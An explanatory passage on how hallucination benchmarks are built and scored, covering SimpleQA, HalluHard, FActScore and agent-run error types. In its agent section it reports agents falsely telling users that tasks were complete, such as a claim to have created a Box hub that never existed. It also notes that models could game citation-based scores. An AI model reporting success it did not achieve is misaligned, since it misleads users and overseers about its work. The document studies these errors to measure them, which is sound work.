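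Filtering can also distort comparisons. A model that answers a question correctly on half its attempts may fail during selection and pass on the retest, so it appears to improve when it hasn't changed. Filtering also puts the models used for it at a disadvantage. Haas and colleagues filtered with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4o and two successors to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, then scored significantly lower on the revised set than on the original, by 3.5 to 4.4 points. But Google's newer Gemini models showed no clear drop, so the effect doesn't extend to every related model.

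Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built the main set of *SEALQA* from questions that models such as GPT-4.1 almost never answered correctly, so an error rate near 100% for those models results from the design.

### An automated question writer

Jackson and colleagues used an agent based on GPT-5 to write the 6,000 questions in AA-Omniscience, which cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. The agent extracts facts from authoritative sources, such as a software project's own documentation, and turns them into questions with short, exact answers. It then revises or discards questions that are ambiguous, too easy or too similar to others.

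The question "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many correct answers, so the revised version asks for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The agent deleted a question about the date of the last change to the Python 3.13 documentation, because the answer is about the document, not the language. To set the difficulty, Jackson and colleagues ran the questions on models from several companies. At launch, only three of 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones.

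This method makes it easy to add topics and replace old questions, because people only have to review the output. But GPT-5 writes, filters and revises everything, so if it misreads a source, the error can survive all three steps. Jackson and colleagues also acknowledge that the wording may suit GPT-5 and related models, and that the sources come mostly from English-speaking countries. To estimate how many questions are faulty, an expert could answer a random sample without seeing the answer key, as SimpleQA's third trainer did.

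### Questions that have no answer

Real users sometimes ask about things that don't exist or that nobody has recorded, so a test needs some such questions. The obvious way to write them is to invent a person, place or paper. Fan and colleagues tested in a controlled experiment whether models treat invented things the same way as real but obscure ones.

The test used 350 short questions. Of these, 150 asked about extremely obscure or invented details in geography, history and science, such as the elevation of a nonexistent Mount Everbriar. The other 200 were split evenly between art and research. In each field, 50 questions asked about real but little-known items and 50 asked about invented ones, using the same templates so that the two sets could be compared directly. The real items included works by lesser-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations.

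The models abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more on the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented title is absent from the training data, whereas an obscure real one may appear just enough to encourage a guess. The extent of hallucination also depended on the model. With reasoning mode on, GPT-5.2 abstained much more, particularly on obscure items, while DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less.

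A test made only of invented things therefore makes models look more accurate than they are. For example, a model might decline 90% of questions about invented papers and make up answers to the rest. On obscure real papers, it might answer 20% correctly, get 50% wrong and decline 30%. The invented-only test would show a 10% error rate and miss the 50% error rate on real papers. It would also give a perfect score to a system that refused every question about an unfamiliar name, even if that system were useless to a librarian. An advantage of invented items is that nobody needs to look up the answer. They are most informative when each is paired with an identically worded question about something real and obscure, and the evaluator reports the two groups separately.

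A false premise is harder to spot when everything else in the question is real. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, a newsletter article, describes a test in which researchers added false premises to multiple-choice questions for models with web search. Grok 4 answered 70% of the questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 19%, close to the 17% expected from guessing among six options.

For questions that do have answers, the abstention rate depends heavily on the prompt. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* reports the research institute's own runs of the 1,000-question set. When the prompt contained only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. In August 2026 Epoch AI added an instruction to guess, and refusals fell below 1% on average across the models it retested. Its scores now measure how much a model can recall, and the model's willingness to answer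 has almost no effect on them.

### What search does to a question set

Without tools, SimpleQA tests a model's recall of facts from training. With search, it mostly tests whether a system can find a page and read a fact from it. GPT-4o alone got 38.2% right, but Fan and colleagues cite 90% for a version with search and 95.1% for GPT-5-thinking with search. If 3% of the questions are faulty, a system that always answered correctly would score about 97%, which leaves about two points to separate GPT-5-thinking with search from any better system.

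DeepSeek reports even higher scores with tools for two of its models, 97.1% for V3.2-Exp and 96.8% for V3.1-Terminus. The gap is 13 questions out of 4,326, which could easily be due to chance. It isn't clear whether either model has reached the ceiling, because finding 28 faults in 1,000 questions is compatible with a fault rate anywhere from about 2% to 4%. A system with search can also match a wrong answer key by finding the page that the trainer used.

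*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the gaps between the leading models are too small to distinguish from noise. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the top scores lie between 98.2% and 99.2%, while the uncertainty in the difference between two scores is about 3.4 points. By this standard, SimpleQA with search is saturated or very close to it. The revised set has the same problem. Haas and colleagues report near-perfect scores on it when models use tools, and they recommend it only for testing recall. Braintrust's *You.com vs built-in web search* (2026) found that giving four models the same search engine narrowed the gap between the most and least accurate from 47.9 points to 5.6. Braintrust is a software company, and its comparison needs independent confirmation.

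A test for search products needs questions that can't be answered from one good page. Claude Opus 4.5 with search still had a hallucination rate of about 30% in HalluHard's longer conversations. SEALQA uses questions for which a search returns conflicting, noisy or unhelpful results.

Including unanswerable questions is also important. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) found that search generally improved accuracy on answerable questions but made models worse at abstaining on unanswerable ones. Models were better at abstaining when the retrieved pages included evidence against an answer. A test with only answerable questions would show the improvement in accuracy but miss the decline in abstention.

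Even a hard search test may partly measure memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) compared models on BrowseComp, a fixed test for web-searching agents, and on a live counterpart designed to reduce the advantage of stored knowledge. Scores ranged from 51 to 77 on BrowseComp and from 28 to 43 on the live test. The live questions might be harder, so the changes in rank are stronger evidence of memory's effect than the lower scores. GLM 5.1 scored higher than DeepSeek v3.2 on BrowseComp (68.0 versus 51.4) but lower on the live test (33.9 versus 37.6).

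### Building tasks for agents

An agent's task needs a correct end state that a program can check. Suppose an agent has to invoice a client for 1,200 Canadian dollars, using a test copy of a company's accounts. The correct end state is one invoice with the right client, amount and currency, and no other change to the accounts. Without the last condition, an agent that sent a wrong invoice and then a right one could pass.

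To test how an agent handles missing information, the task writer removes every mention of the currency from the files. The agent should now ask before sending anything, and a simulated user can reply "Canadian dollars" so that the correct end state stays the same. To test how it handles a false premise, the task writer has the user state that the client pays in US dollars when the signed contract specifies Canadian. The task writer has to decide beforehand whether the agent may follow the contract and report the conflict, or must stop and ask. There should also be a version in which the user is right, because otherwise an agent that disputes every instruction will get full marks.

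The same mistake, entering US dollars, can then occur under three kinds of feedback.

| Feedback | What follows the wrong entry |
|---|---|
| Immediate | The invoicing tool rejects it |
| Late | The tool accepts it, and a comparison with the bank records fails ten steps later |
| Absent | The tool accepts it, and nothing later draws attention to it |

The instructions, files and tool descriptions should be identical in all three versions. The agent should then make the initial mistake equally often in each, apart from chance. A large difference would suggest that one version reveals the problem. After the mistake, the evaluator records whether the agent corrects it, how many steps it has to redo and whether the end state is right. These results give separate estimates of c and r for the cost formula. The rejection message shouldn't name the correct currency, or the immediate version will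 only test whether the agent can copy it.

If the agent makes the mistake in 20% of runs, 100 runs yield only about 20 mistakes, and the share it corrects will be uncertain by roughly 20 percentage points either way. A more efficient method is to start every run just after the wrong entry, with a record of earlier steps in which the agent appears to have made it, so that all 100 runs contain the mistake. Agents might treat an inherited mistake differently from their own, so a smaller number of ordinary runs is needed as a check. The record of earlier steps should stay visible to the agent because earlier errors can recur. In Fan and colleagues' conversations, 4% to 20% of the incorrect references in the first answer to a research question came up again later, depending on the model.

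### Leakage, outdated answers and openness

An item leaks when its question and answer get into a model's training data. The model can then pass by recalling the test answers, and its score no longer represents its knowledge of similar facts. Epoch AI suspects this happened with Qwen3-Max-Instruct on SimpleQA Verified. A system with search may also find a published answer key on the web, even if the item was not in its training data.

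Jackson and colleagues published only 10% of their questions, which they chose so that models scored about the same on them as on the full set. Matching the scores also provides a check for leakage, because a model that later does much better on the public questions has probably seen them. With 600 public and 5,400 private questions and an accuracy of around 40%, the gap would have to exceed about four percentage points to rule out chance. The public set averages only 14 questions per topic, which is too few for results on individual topics.

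Answer keys also go out of date as facts change. Wei and colleagues avoided changing facts, and *The FACTS Leaderboard* accepts only questions that concern permanent facts or specify a date, such as who was US president in 1995. These restrictions keep the key valid for years but exclude questions about current prices, laws and office-holders, where outdated training data does the most harm. A test that includes such questions needs a date on every answer and someone to recheck the answers. Replacing the questions regularly helps with both leakage and outdated answers, but scores from different months are then hard to compare unless some questions stay the same.

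Norman and colleagues argue that hallucination tests should be repeatable, open and written with experts in the field. They call a test repeatable if developers can run it themselves while building a model. When a public leaderboard is the only way to get a score, teams have a reason to keep submitting until something works. In 2015 one research team claimed a large improvement on the state of the art after submitting 200 models to a contest, more than all the other entrants combined. Keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent this, because teams learn a little about them from every score.

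The researchers argue that experts have to take part from the start, partly because of their experience with a set of 64 questions. A political practitioner helped write both the questions and the answers about voting. For medicine, the researchers wrote the questions from public material, and a physician then supplied plausible diagnoses. One medical question lists joint pain, morning stiffness and swollen fingers and asks whether the user has psoriatic arthritis. A clinician would normally want an examination and tests before answering, so an expert involved earlier might have rewritten the question or counted a request for more information as the correct response.

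Norman and colleagues want the questions, code and scores all to be public, which conflicts with keeping questions out of training data. But keeping questions private makes them harder for outsiders to check. Haas and colleagues found the 119 Colombian questions only because OpenAI had published the whole set, and outsiders can't search the 90% of AA-Omniscience that remains private. A reasonable compromise is to publish the writing rules, the grading code and a practice set from the start, let outside experts inspect the private questions, and release each batch when a new one replaces it. Faults in a batch would then come to light after it had affected some rankings, but developers could still correct the old scores.

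## Measuring errors in long answers and conversations

A judge can grade an answer to a SimpleQA question by comparing it with a short answer key. A short key doesn't work for a page of advice on a medical guideline, because two good answers may contain different facts and one answer may mix true and false claims. Evaluators therefore divide a long answer into claims and check each one separately.

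### Checking an answer claim by claim

Suppose a chatbot writes: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won two Nobel Prizes, both in physics, and remains an inspiration to scientists everywhere."

The judge first splits the text into claims that make sense on their own, replacing "she" with "Marie Curie". The five claims cover the birthplace, the birth year, the two prizes, the field of both prizes, and the inspiration. The last is a matter of opinion, so the judge discards it. The judge then looks for evidence on the other four and decides whether it supports them. Curie's second prize was in chemistry, so one claim out of four is false and the error rate is 25%.

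Every step involves a choice that can change this figure. If the judge treats "born in Warsaw in 1867" as one claim and "won two Nobel Prizes, both in physics" as another, one of the two claims is false and the error rate for the same text is 50%. Error rates are therefore comparable only if the judge splits all the answers the same way.

The measured error rate also depends on which claims are discarded. HalluHard, a multi-turn conversation benchmark by Fan and colleagues, has its judge skip hedged statements in legal answers. Under such a rule, a model that writes "the second prize may have been in physics" can avoid an error that would count against a model that stated the same claim directly.

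A claim for which the judge finds no evidence is harder to classify, because it may be false or the evidence may be on a page that the judge can't open. Such claims are best reported separately, because counting them as errors penalises true but obscure claims, and counting them as correct rewards claims that nobody can check.

Claim checking also misses omissions. An answer about a drug can contain ten true claims and leave out the one interaction that would harm the patient. Fan and colleagues mention a benchmark, KnowMT-Bench, that compares answers with a list of facts they must include. This works when an expert can list those facts in advance, which is difficult for open-ended questions.

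### FActScore, LongFact and SAFE

In *FActScore* (2023), Min, Krishna and colleagues asked language models for biographies, split these into short factual claims, and calculated the share that Wikipedia supported. This share is called precision:

P = S/(S + N)

where S is the number of supported claims and N the number of unsupported ones. The weakness of precision is that it rewards models for writing very little. A biography that consists only of "Marie Curie was a scientist" gets 100%.

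*Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024) added a measure of how much the answer contains. The paper introduced LongFact, a set of prompts on 38 topics that call for long answers, and SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), an automated judge that checks claims with Google Search. True recall would require a list of every fact that a good answer should include. LongFact's developers replaced that list with a number, K, which stands for how many facts the user wants:

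R_K = min(S/K, 1)

F1@K = 2·P·R_K/(P + R_K)

The score is zero if S is zero. This kind of average is low whenever either of its parts is low, so an accurate answer that says almost nothing still scores low. With K set to 10, the one-sentence biography has perfect precision but a recall of 0.1, and it scores 0.18. Supported claims beyond the first K don't raise recall.

Consider two invented answers to the same question, one with 10 claims and the other with 40.

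| | 10 claims | 40 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims that are false | 20% | 10% |
| False claims | 2 | 4 |
| True claims | 8 | 36 |
| F1@10 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| F1@40 | 0.32 | 0.90 |

A reader who wants a single date from the answer needs the share of claims that are false, because it gives the chance that the date is wrong. An editor who plans to publish the whole answer needs the number of false claims, because each one will be printed unless the editor catches it. For a dosage schedule, which a single mistake can ruin, the most useful figure is the share of answers with no errors.

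The choice between the two answers can also depend on the penalty for an error, C. If every true claim earns 1 point and every false one loses C points, the short answer scores 8 − 2C and the long one 36 − 4C, so the long answer is better as long as C is below 14. But if the reader needs only eight facts and gains nothing from the rest, the scores become 8 − 2C and 8 − 4C, and the short answer is better for any C above zero. The long answer would still score higher on F1@8, by 0.95 to 0.89, because the formula includes the share of false claims but not their number. An evaluator who uses F1@K should therefore also publish the average number of false claims per answer.

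SAFE made this kind of checking possible without annotators, but it judges claims from limited evidence. As Fan and colleagues describe it, a model spends five rounds on each claim, writing a search query and reading the results each time, and then judges whether the claim is supported. It sees only the snippets on the results page. In one case, SAFE rejected a claim about leptoquarks, a type of hypothetical particle, because the snippets showed only that the cited article was a general review of the subject, although the full article discussed the effect in question. A vague snippet can also seem to confirm a false claim.

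LongFact has also become too easy. Its questions are about well-documented topics, and Fan and colleagues cite an error rate of around 1% for the GPT-5 family even without web access.

### HalluHard's questions and judge

Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard to be difficult even for models with search. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research and medicine, and 200 on coding. Experts in each field reviewed the questions.

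Most of the legal questions come from an existing test of legal research tools. One asks whether a witness may testify that, the night before an alleged assault, a mechanic talked about leaving to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. GPT-5-mini wrote the research questions from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023, half with 5 to 30 citations and half with more than 1,000. It also wrote the medical questions, using published guidelines such as those NICE issues in England. The coding questions cover Python, R, Scala and Elixir. One asks for five Scala libraries that implement a particular method for synchronising servers. If fewer than five exist, a model that tries to be helpful may invent the rest.

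Each conversation has three turns. The model under test answers an opening question and then two follow-up questions. A second language model plays the user and writes each follow-up after reading the conversation so far. Every question comes with an instruction to support factual claims with in-text citations.

In law, research and medicine, the judge extracts claims that have a citation and checks five from each answer. The published results use 100 of the 250 opening questions in each of these domains, which gives at most 1,500 claims per model and domain. The judge searches the web for up to five rounds but stops earlier if it has enough evidence. Unlike SAFE, it can open the pages and PDFs it finds. It then selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words, and answers two questions. Does the source exist as cited? Does it support the claim? If either answer is no, the claim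 counts as a hallucination. (In a small test on research questions, the judge agreed with two human annotators on about 88% of its decisions about support.)

For coding, the judge looks for invented packages, installation commands, functions and arguments, and marks the whole response as hallucinated if it finds even one. The coding part uses all 200 opening questions, or 600 responses per model.

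### The main results

These are the hallucination rates, in per cent, for two leading models from late 2025. Newer models may do better.

| Domain | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medicine | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Coding | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
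| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved the average error rate for Opus 4.5 and lowered it by almost a third for GPT-5.2-thinking. Nearly all of Opus 4.5's improvement came from research and medicine, and its error rate in coding rose slightly. GPT-5.2-thinking improved most in research, medicine and coding but not in law. A law firm and a software company could reasonably choose different models from this table, regardless of the averages.

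The average also combines two different units. The coding row gives the share of responses with at least one fault, while the other rows give the share of claims that are faulty. If each coding response contained 20 packages, functions and arguments in total, each with an independent 1.5% chance of being invented, about 26% of responses would contain an error. Opus 4.5 without search has a coding rate of 25.7%, which could therefore reflect far fewer mistakes per item than its legal rate of 44.8%. Conversely, if failures were independent, a rate of 29.6% per claim would put at least one failure in 83% of five-claim answers. Failures probably cluster, which would make the true share lower.

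The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reported that Opus 4.5 with search gave incorrect information in nearly a third of cases. HalluHard's figures don't quite support that, because the benchmark also counts a true claim as a failure if the cited source doesn't back it up.

The judge fails a claim unless the source supports every part of it, so it fails more claims that aren't false. One answer cited a 2006 book by the psychologist Carol Dweck for advice on helping students who struggle. The judge accepted that the book presents struggle as a chance to learn, but it failed the claim because the answer included sample questions for physics students, such as "Can you draw a diagram?", that aren't in the book. The human annotators had accepted the claim. A user who wants to know what Dweck wrote might agree with the judge, but a teacher looking for sound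 advice would have little reason to call this an error.

### Sources that don't exist and sources that don't support the claim

In the research domain, Fan and colleagues report failed references and unsupported content separately. With search, the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a failed reference dropped from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share with unsupported content dropped from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2-thinking, failed references dropped from 28.1% to 6.4% and unsupported content from 73.8% to 51.6%.

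These categories overlap because a claim with an invented source usually fails on content too. Subtracting the rate of failed references from the total hallucination rate gives the rate of claims whose source is real but doesn't support them.

| Model | Failed reference | Real source, unsupported claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 45.4 | 84.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0 | 22.6 | 29.6 |
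| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1 | 47.2 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4 | 46.2 | 52.6 |

Search halved this second group for Opus 4.5 but hardly changed it for GPT-5.2-thinking. GPT-5.2-thinking improved almost entirely by citing papers that exist, and about half of the claims it attributed to real sources still lacked support.

Fan and colleagues suggest two reasons. The models couldn't open PDF files from the links they retrieved, so they often had to describe a paper without reading it. Claude also cited more encyclopedic sources, while GPT cited more research papers. An encyclopedia article is easier to read and summarise correctly, so part of the difference between the models may come from their choice of sources. A researcher who needs the original papers would gain less from Claude's lower rate than the table suggests.

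The judge also rejects references to real sources if a detail is wrong. It rejected one journal citation because the page range ended at 644 instead of 645. An evaluator who wants to know how often a model makes up papers should therefore count small citation errors separately.

As with court citations, users can spot an invented paper with a quick search, but checking whether a real paper supports a claim takes far longer. The annotators who tested the judge needed about ten hours to check roughly 120 claims. Giving models web search mostly removes errors that users could have caught themselves.

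To apply the cost formula, suppose users catch 90% of failed references but only 20% of unsupported claims with real sources, and that a repair costs 0.5 and an uncaught error costs 5. A failed reference then costs 0.95 on average, and an unsupported claim with a real source costs 4.1. If every failure were a real error, search would cut GPT-5.2-thinking's hallucination rate by 30% but the expected cost per claim by only 11%. The catch rates are invented, but any large difference between them would have a similar effect.

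The reverse problem, a correct answer with a wrong citation, is also common. The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers but point to the wrong sources* describes CiteVQA, a test with 1,897 questions about 711 PDF documents that average about 40 pages. A model must answer each question and cite the exact paragraph, table or figure that contains the evidence. GPT-5.4 scored 87.1 for its answers alone but 59 when the citation also had to be right. The best of the 20 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 76 on the combined measure.

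CiteVQA requires a more exact location than HalluHard, so the size of the gap doesn't apply to HalluHard. But the gap does suggest that a citation failure is weak evidence that a claim is false. A benchmark for long answers should report three figures: how many claims are false, how many cite a source that can't be found, and how many cite a real source that doesn't support them.

### Why later answers can be worse

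Hallucination rates in law, research and medicine rose from the first turn to the third. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own mistakes, since each answer depends on the conversation so far. As evidence, they cite incorrect references that reappeared after the first answer: 34 of 166 (20%) for GPT-5.2 without reasoning, but only 10 of 256 (4%) for Opus 4.5.

Ten references spread over 200 later answers can't account for much of a rise, so direct repetition probably explains little of it, at least for Opus 4.5. A model can also build on a false claim without citing the same source again. The follow-up questions may also be harder. In legal conversations, the simulated user is instructed to ask something specific and focused on precedents, cases or principles, which may push the conversation towards details on which the model is less reliable.

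In coding, the rate fell over the course of the conversation. Fan and colleagues explain that these conversations tend to start with a broad request to build something and narrow to fixing one function or handling one unusual case, which leaves less room for invention. HalluHard measures the share of coding responses that contain an error, which may exaggerate the decline. If the chance of inventing each item stays at 1.5% but the response shrinks from 20 items to 8, that share falls from 26% to 11%. The programmer still benefits from fewer errors, although the model is no more reliable per item.

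An experiment could separate the effect of earlier mistakes from that of harder questions. The evaluator would take conversations whose first answer contains an error and make a copy of each with the error corrected. The model would then answer the same follow-up question in both versions. Any consistent difference in new errors would come from the earlier mistake.

A conversation also needs a rule for counting repeated errors. If a model gives a wrong treatment threshold in its first answer and repeats it in the next two, the judge finds three false claims, all from one mistake. A developer who wants to fix the model should count one mistake. For a user, the repetitions matter because each later answer that relies on the threshold has to be revised once the mistake is found. It is therefore useful to track each error from the answer where it first appears and record whether later answers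 repeat it, build on it, correct it or stop using it. The number of answers that depend on the error gives a rough idea of the repair cost, r.

### Simulated users

Simulating the user with a language model makes it cheap to run hundreds of conversations, but the simulated user behaves in a narrower range of ways than real people do. HalluHard's simulated user has to ask a natural and engaging question that builds on the previous answer. It has no instruction to check citations, express doubt or provide a missing fact. In an example on HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, the tested model wrongly describes SimpleQA as covering time-sensitive knowledge. The simulated user then calls the benchmark simplistic and asks about open-ended tests, but doesn't mention the error.

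Real users sometimes object to a model's claims, as some did in Liu and colleagues' study of planted errors. An objection can make a model correct a mistake or abandon a true claim, and HalluHard measures neither. An evaluator could instruct the simulated user to challenge some true claims and some false ones, in proportions taken from real conversations, and report the results for each type separately.

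Follow-up questions also depend on the model's earlier answers, so each model faces slightly different ones. A model that gives a detailed first answer may receive a more demanding second question than a model that gives a vague one. Giving every model the same follow-up questions would remove this difference, but some of the questions would fit the conversation badly. A reasonable compromise is to compare models on the first turn, where the questions are identical, and use later turns to study how each model changes over the conversation.

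### Required citations

The instruction to cite sources gives the judge something to check, and it suits legal and medical products whose users need references. But it also requires a model without search to recall titles, dates and page numbers along with the facts, which creates more opportunities for error than in an ordinary chat answer. The rates of 84% and 86% for Opus 4.5 in research and medicine therefore probably overstate how often its everyday answers on these subjects are false. HalluHard has no comparison run without the instruction, so the size of this effect is unknown.

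Requiring citations can also hide errors. The extractor keeps only claims with a source attached, so the judge never checks false claims that lack a citation. A model could lower its measured error rate by citing only its safest claims. Evaluators can address this by reporting how many factual claims have no citation and checking a sample of them against the facts.

### Five claims per answer

Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a model can improve its precision by making fewer and less informative claims. They argue that checking a fixed number of randomly chosen claims per answer reduces this problem and keeps models comparable. This sampling stops the longest answers from dominating the result. But a model that makes only five cautious claims per answer can still get a lower error rate than one that makes 25 useful ones, and the sample doesn't show what the first model left out.

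The sample also doesn't show how many errors each answer contains. In the test of the judge on ten research answers, the extractor found 128 claims, or almost 13 per answer, so a sample of five would leave more than half of them unchecked. HalluHard would give two models the same score if 30% of each model's claims failed, even if one wrote 8 claims per answer and the other 25. The first would average 2.4 failed claims per answer and the second 7.5.

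Checking the same number of claims from each answer can even misstate the share of claims that are false. Suppose a model writes a short answer with 5 claims, all true, and a long one with 45 claims, 18 of them false. Overall, 36% of its claims are false. Someone who randomly samples five claims from each answer would find, on average, no false claims in the first and two in the second, for a rate of 20%. That is the average of the two answers' error rates, 0% and 40%.

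An evaluator can keep the small samples and still estimate the number of errors by recording how many claims each answer contains. If answer i has mᵢ claims, and fᵢ of the sᵢ claims in its sample are false, the estimated number of false claims per answer is

F = (1/n)·Σ mᵢ·fᵢ/sᵢ

where n is the number of answers. In the example, the long answer contributes 45 × 2/5 = 18 and the short one 0, so F is 9. The estimate for a single answer is very rough, because one more false claim in the sample would add 9 to the long answer's total, but the average over a few hundred answers is much steadier. The extra count costs little, since the extractor has to read the whole answer anyway.

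## Measuring errors in an agent's run

When an agent finishes a task, the user usually gets a short report and some changed files or records. A judge could check the report claim by claim, like any other answer, but most of what the agent asserted or assumed is in the record of the run. A judge who sees only the end product can't tell how many errors the agent made during the run or how many it corrected, and may not notice if the report is false.

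### Why the outcome is not enough

An agent can make false statements during a run and still reach the right answer. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on problems in Chinese law. A language model checked each run for 27 types of error. Nineteen are legal errors, which concern the law or the facts of the case, such as citing a statute that doesn't exist. The other eight are process errors, such as misreading a tool's output. Among runs that answered a fixed-answer question correctly, on average 68% contained at least one legal error and 37% at least one process error.

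Both shares are probably higher than in everyday legal work, because Zhou and colleagues kept fixed-answer questions only if six other models had failed them on all four attempts. A judge that checks for many types of error will also flag some that aren't there. If it wrongly flagged each of the 19 legal types in 2% of runs, independently, 32% of flawless runs would appear to contain a legal error. Even so, a right answer in this test is weak evidence of sound reasoning. This matters more to a lawyer who copies the reasoning into a brief than to someone who only wants to know the likely verdict.

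An agent can also fail without making a false assumption. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) tested nine models on office tasks in copies of Slack (messages), Box (files), Linear (project management) and Google Calendar. In one task, the model Devstral had to find certain events and set up three notifications. It searched more than 60 calendars one at a time and reached the 40-turn limit before setting up any notifications. It failed because its method was too slow, not because it relied on anything untrue. Counting every failed task as a factual error would therefore overstate the number of factual errors.

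The most misleading outcome is a failure that the agent reports as a success. Pysklo and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to create a hub, a shared collection of documents in Box, and to add the evaluation results from one folder. The agent didn't have Box's documentation. It never created the hub, but in its closing message it claimed that the hub existed and contained eight files, and that it had checked the result.

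### What to record at each step

To find where a run went wrong, an evaluator needs to know what the agent asserted or assumed, what evidence it had and what it did at each step, as well as when something exposed the error and whether the agent repaired it. The following record of the hub task starts after two steps in which the agent correctly found the folder and its eight files.

| Part of the run | Assertion or assumption | Evidence | Action | Exposed | Repaired |
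|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3 | The files can go into an existing collection | None | Asks Box to add them | At once, by a reply with only empty fields | No |
| Steps 4 and 5 | The only collection is "Favorites" (true) | Box's list of collections | Takes no further action | No error to expose | Not needed |
| Closing message | The hub exists and holds eight checked files | Both replies from Box contradict this | Reports success to the user | Not during the run | No |

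The judge often has to infer what to enter in the assertion column. If an agent calls a tool without explaining why, the judge has to work out what must be true for the call to make sense. If the agent does write out its reasoning, the judge should still compare it with the action, because the two can differ.

Recording the evidence lets evaluators separate errors the agent introduced from those it copied from a source. If a price list contains an outdated figure and the agent copies it into an invoice, the invoice is wrong but the figure is grounded. A better model might make the same mistake, and the remedy is to correct the price list.

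The record of when an error was exposed needs up to three entries: when contrary evidence first appeared in the run, when the agent acknowledged it, and when the agent finished the repair. In the runs that Duan and colleagues studied, most of the delay came after the agent had recognized the error. A single figure for delay would combine slow recognition with slow repair, and better monitoring might fix the first but not the second.

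### Types of error

Pysklo and colleagues define several kinds of hallucination in agents' runs. The table below illustrates five of them. Four of the examples come from their tests, and the example of invented context comes from *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of agents' decisions in situations that invite false assumptions.

| Type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
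| Invented parameter | The agent supplies an identifier, date or address that neither the user nor a tool gave it | Slack returned the identifier of a conversation, and two steps later Gemini 3 Flash used a different one |
| Action never performed | The agent claims to have done something that the run doesn't contain | Claude Haiku 4.5 reported creating a hub but had sent no request to create one |
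| False claim of completion | The agent reports that the task is finished when it isn't | gpt-oss-120b forgot to delete an old calendar, then reported that every part of the task was complete |
| Imagined capability | The agent relies on a function or ability that a tool doesn't have | gpt-oss-120b asked Linear for `issueStates`, which doesn't exist |
| Invented context | The agent refers to information that appears nowhere in its instructions, the run or the tools' replies | A colleague asked which department had organised a meeting, and an agent using a DeepSeek model answered "Engineering" without any basis |

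The types of error can overlap. Pysklo and colleagues present the forgotten calendar as a reasoning failure and the request for `issueStates` as a wrong choice of function. Both labels are reasonable, because forgetting the calendar caused the false report, and the agent chose a function it had imagined. A run can have several labels, but an evaluator who adds them up may count one mistake twice.

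Pysklo and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to label 3,955 usable runs, about half of them with documentation and half without, and it marked 36.8% as containing a hallucination. This headline figure leaves out invented parameters, which they grouped with misused ones in a separate category covering 43.3% of runs. The share of runs with an invention of any kind could therefore be anywhere from 36.8% to 80.1%. Gemini 3 Flash was also one of the nine models tested, which is a reason to be cautious about its ranking.

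Pysklo and colleagues also distinguish assumption errors, in which an agent tries a value without checking it, from hallucinations, in which it presents a made-up value as known. In one task, gpt-oss-120b had to give an issue high priority in Linear. It sent the word "HIGH", and Linear rejected it because the field required a whole number. The agent then tried 3, but the right value was 2. Whether the agent was guessing or sounded certain doesn't affect a count of factual errors, because it acted on a false assumption either way. It matters more that Linear's type check, which caught the first mistake, couldn't catch the second because 3 is a whole number.

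### Freezing the run at a decision

Agents rarely take the same path twice, so it is hard to test several models in the same difficult situation. To solve this, Zhang and colleagues ran agents in six existing test environments, including web browsing, office work and programming, and looked for steps where an agent could easily make a false assumption but had enough information to avoid it. At each such step, they saved the instructions, the earlier actions and the latest screen or tool output. They then gave every model the same saved material and had it choose only the next action.

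In one saved situation, the agent has to message several people about their invalid passwords. It has just written to Mike Chen and tried to open a conversation with Mark Johnson, but the click failed and the screen still shows the conversation with Mike. An agent that assumes the click worked will send Mark's password details to Mike.

The language model o4-mini wrote further versions of some situations, for example by changing the question a colleague asks. It also judged each response as faithful, incomplete or hallucinated. A response counts as incomplete if, for example, the agent keeps searching for a button that doesn't exist but neither invents it nor reports the problem. The table gives the hallucination rate, which is the percentage of responses judged hallucinated, for two models.

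| Situation | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Someone asks for information the agent doesn't have | 37.1 | 32.3 |
| The last action didn't have the expected effect | 20.5 | 38.5 |
| The goal is impossible | 45.7 | 59.3 |
| The instructions are ambiguous, incomplete or misleading | 20.3 | 34.8 |
| The earlier steps repeat themselves | 32.5 | 34.5 |
| The earlier steps produced error messages | 18.5 | 31.1 |
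| A pop-up appears | 15.0 | 0.0 |
| Overall | 29.0 | 33.9 |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. The results for each situation are more informative than the totals. GPT-4o ignored every pop-up but acted on a false assumption in more than half of the impossible tasks, so it would look far more reliable on a test with many pop-ups than on one with many impossible requests.

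The rates apply only to situations that Zhang and colleagues chose because they were difficult. If 5% of steps in ordinary use involve such a situation and the agent makes an error in 30% of those, these situations cause errors in 1.5% of all steps.
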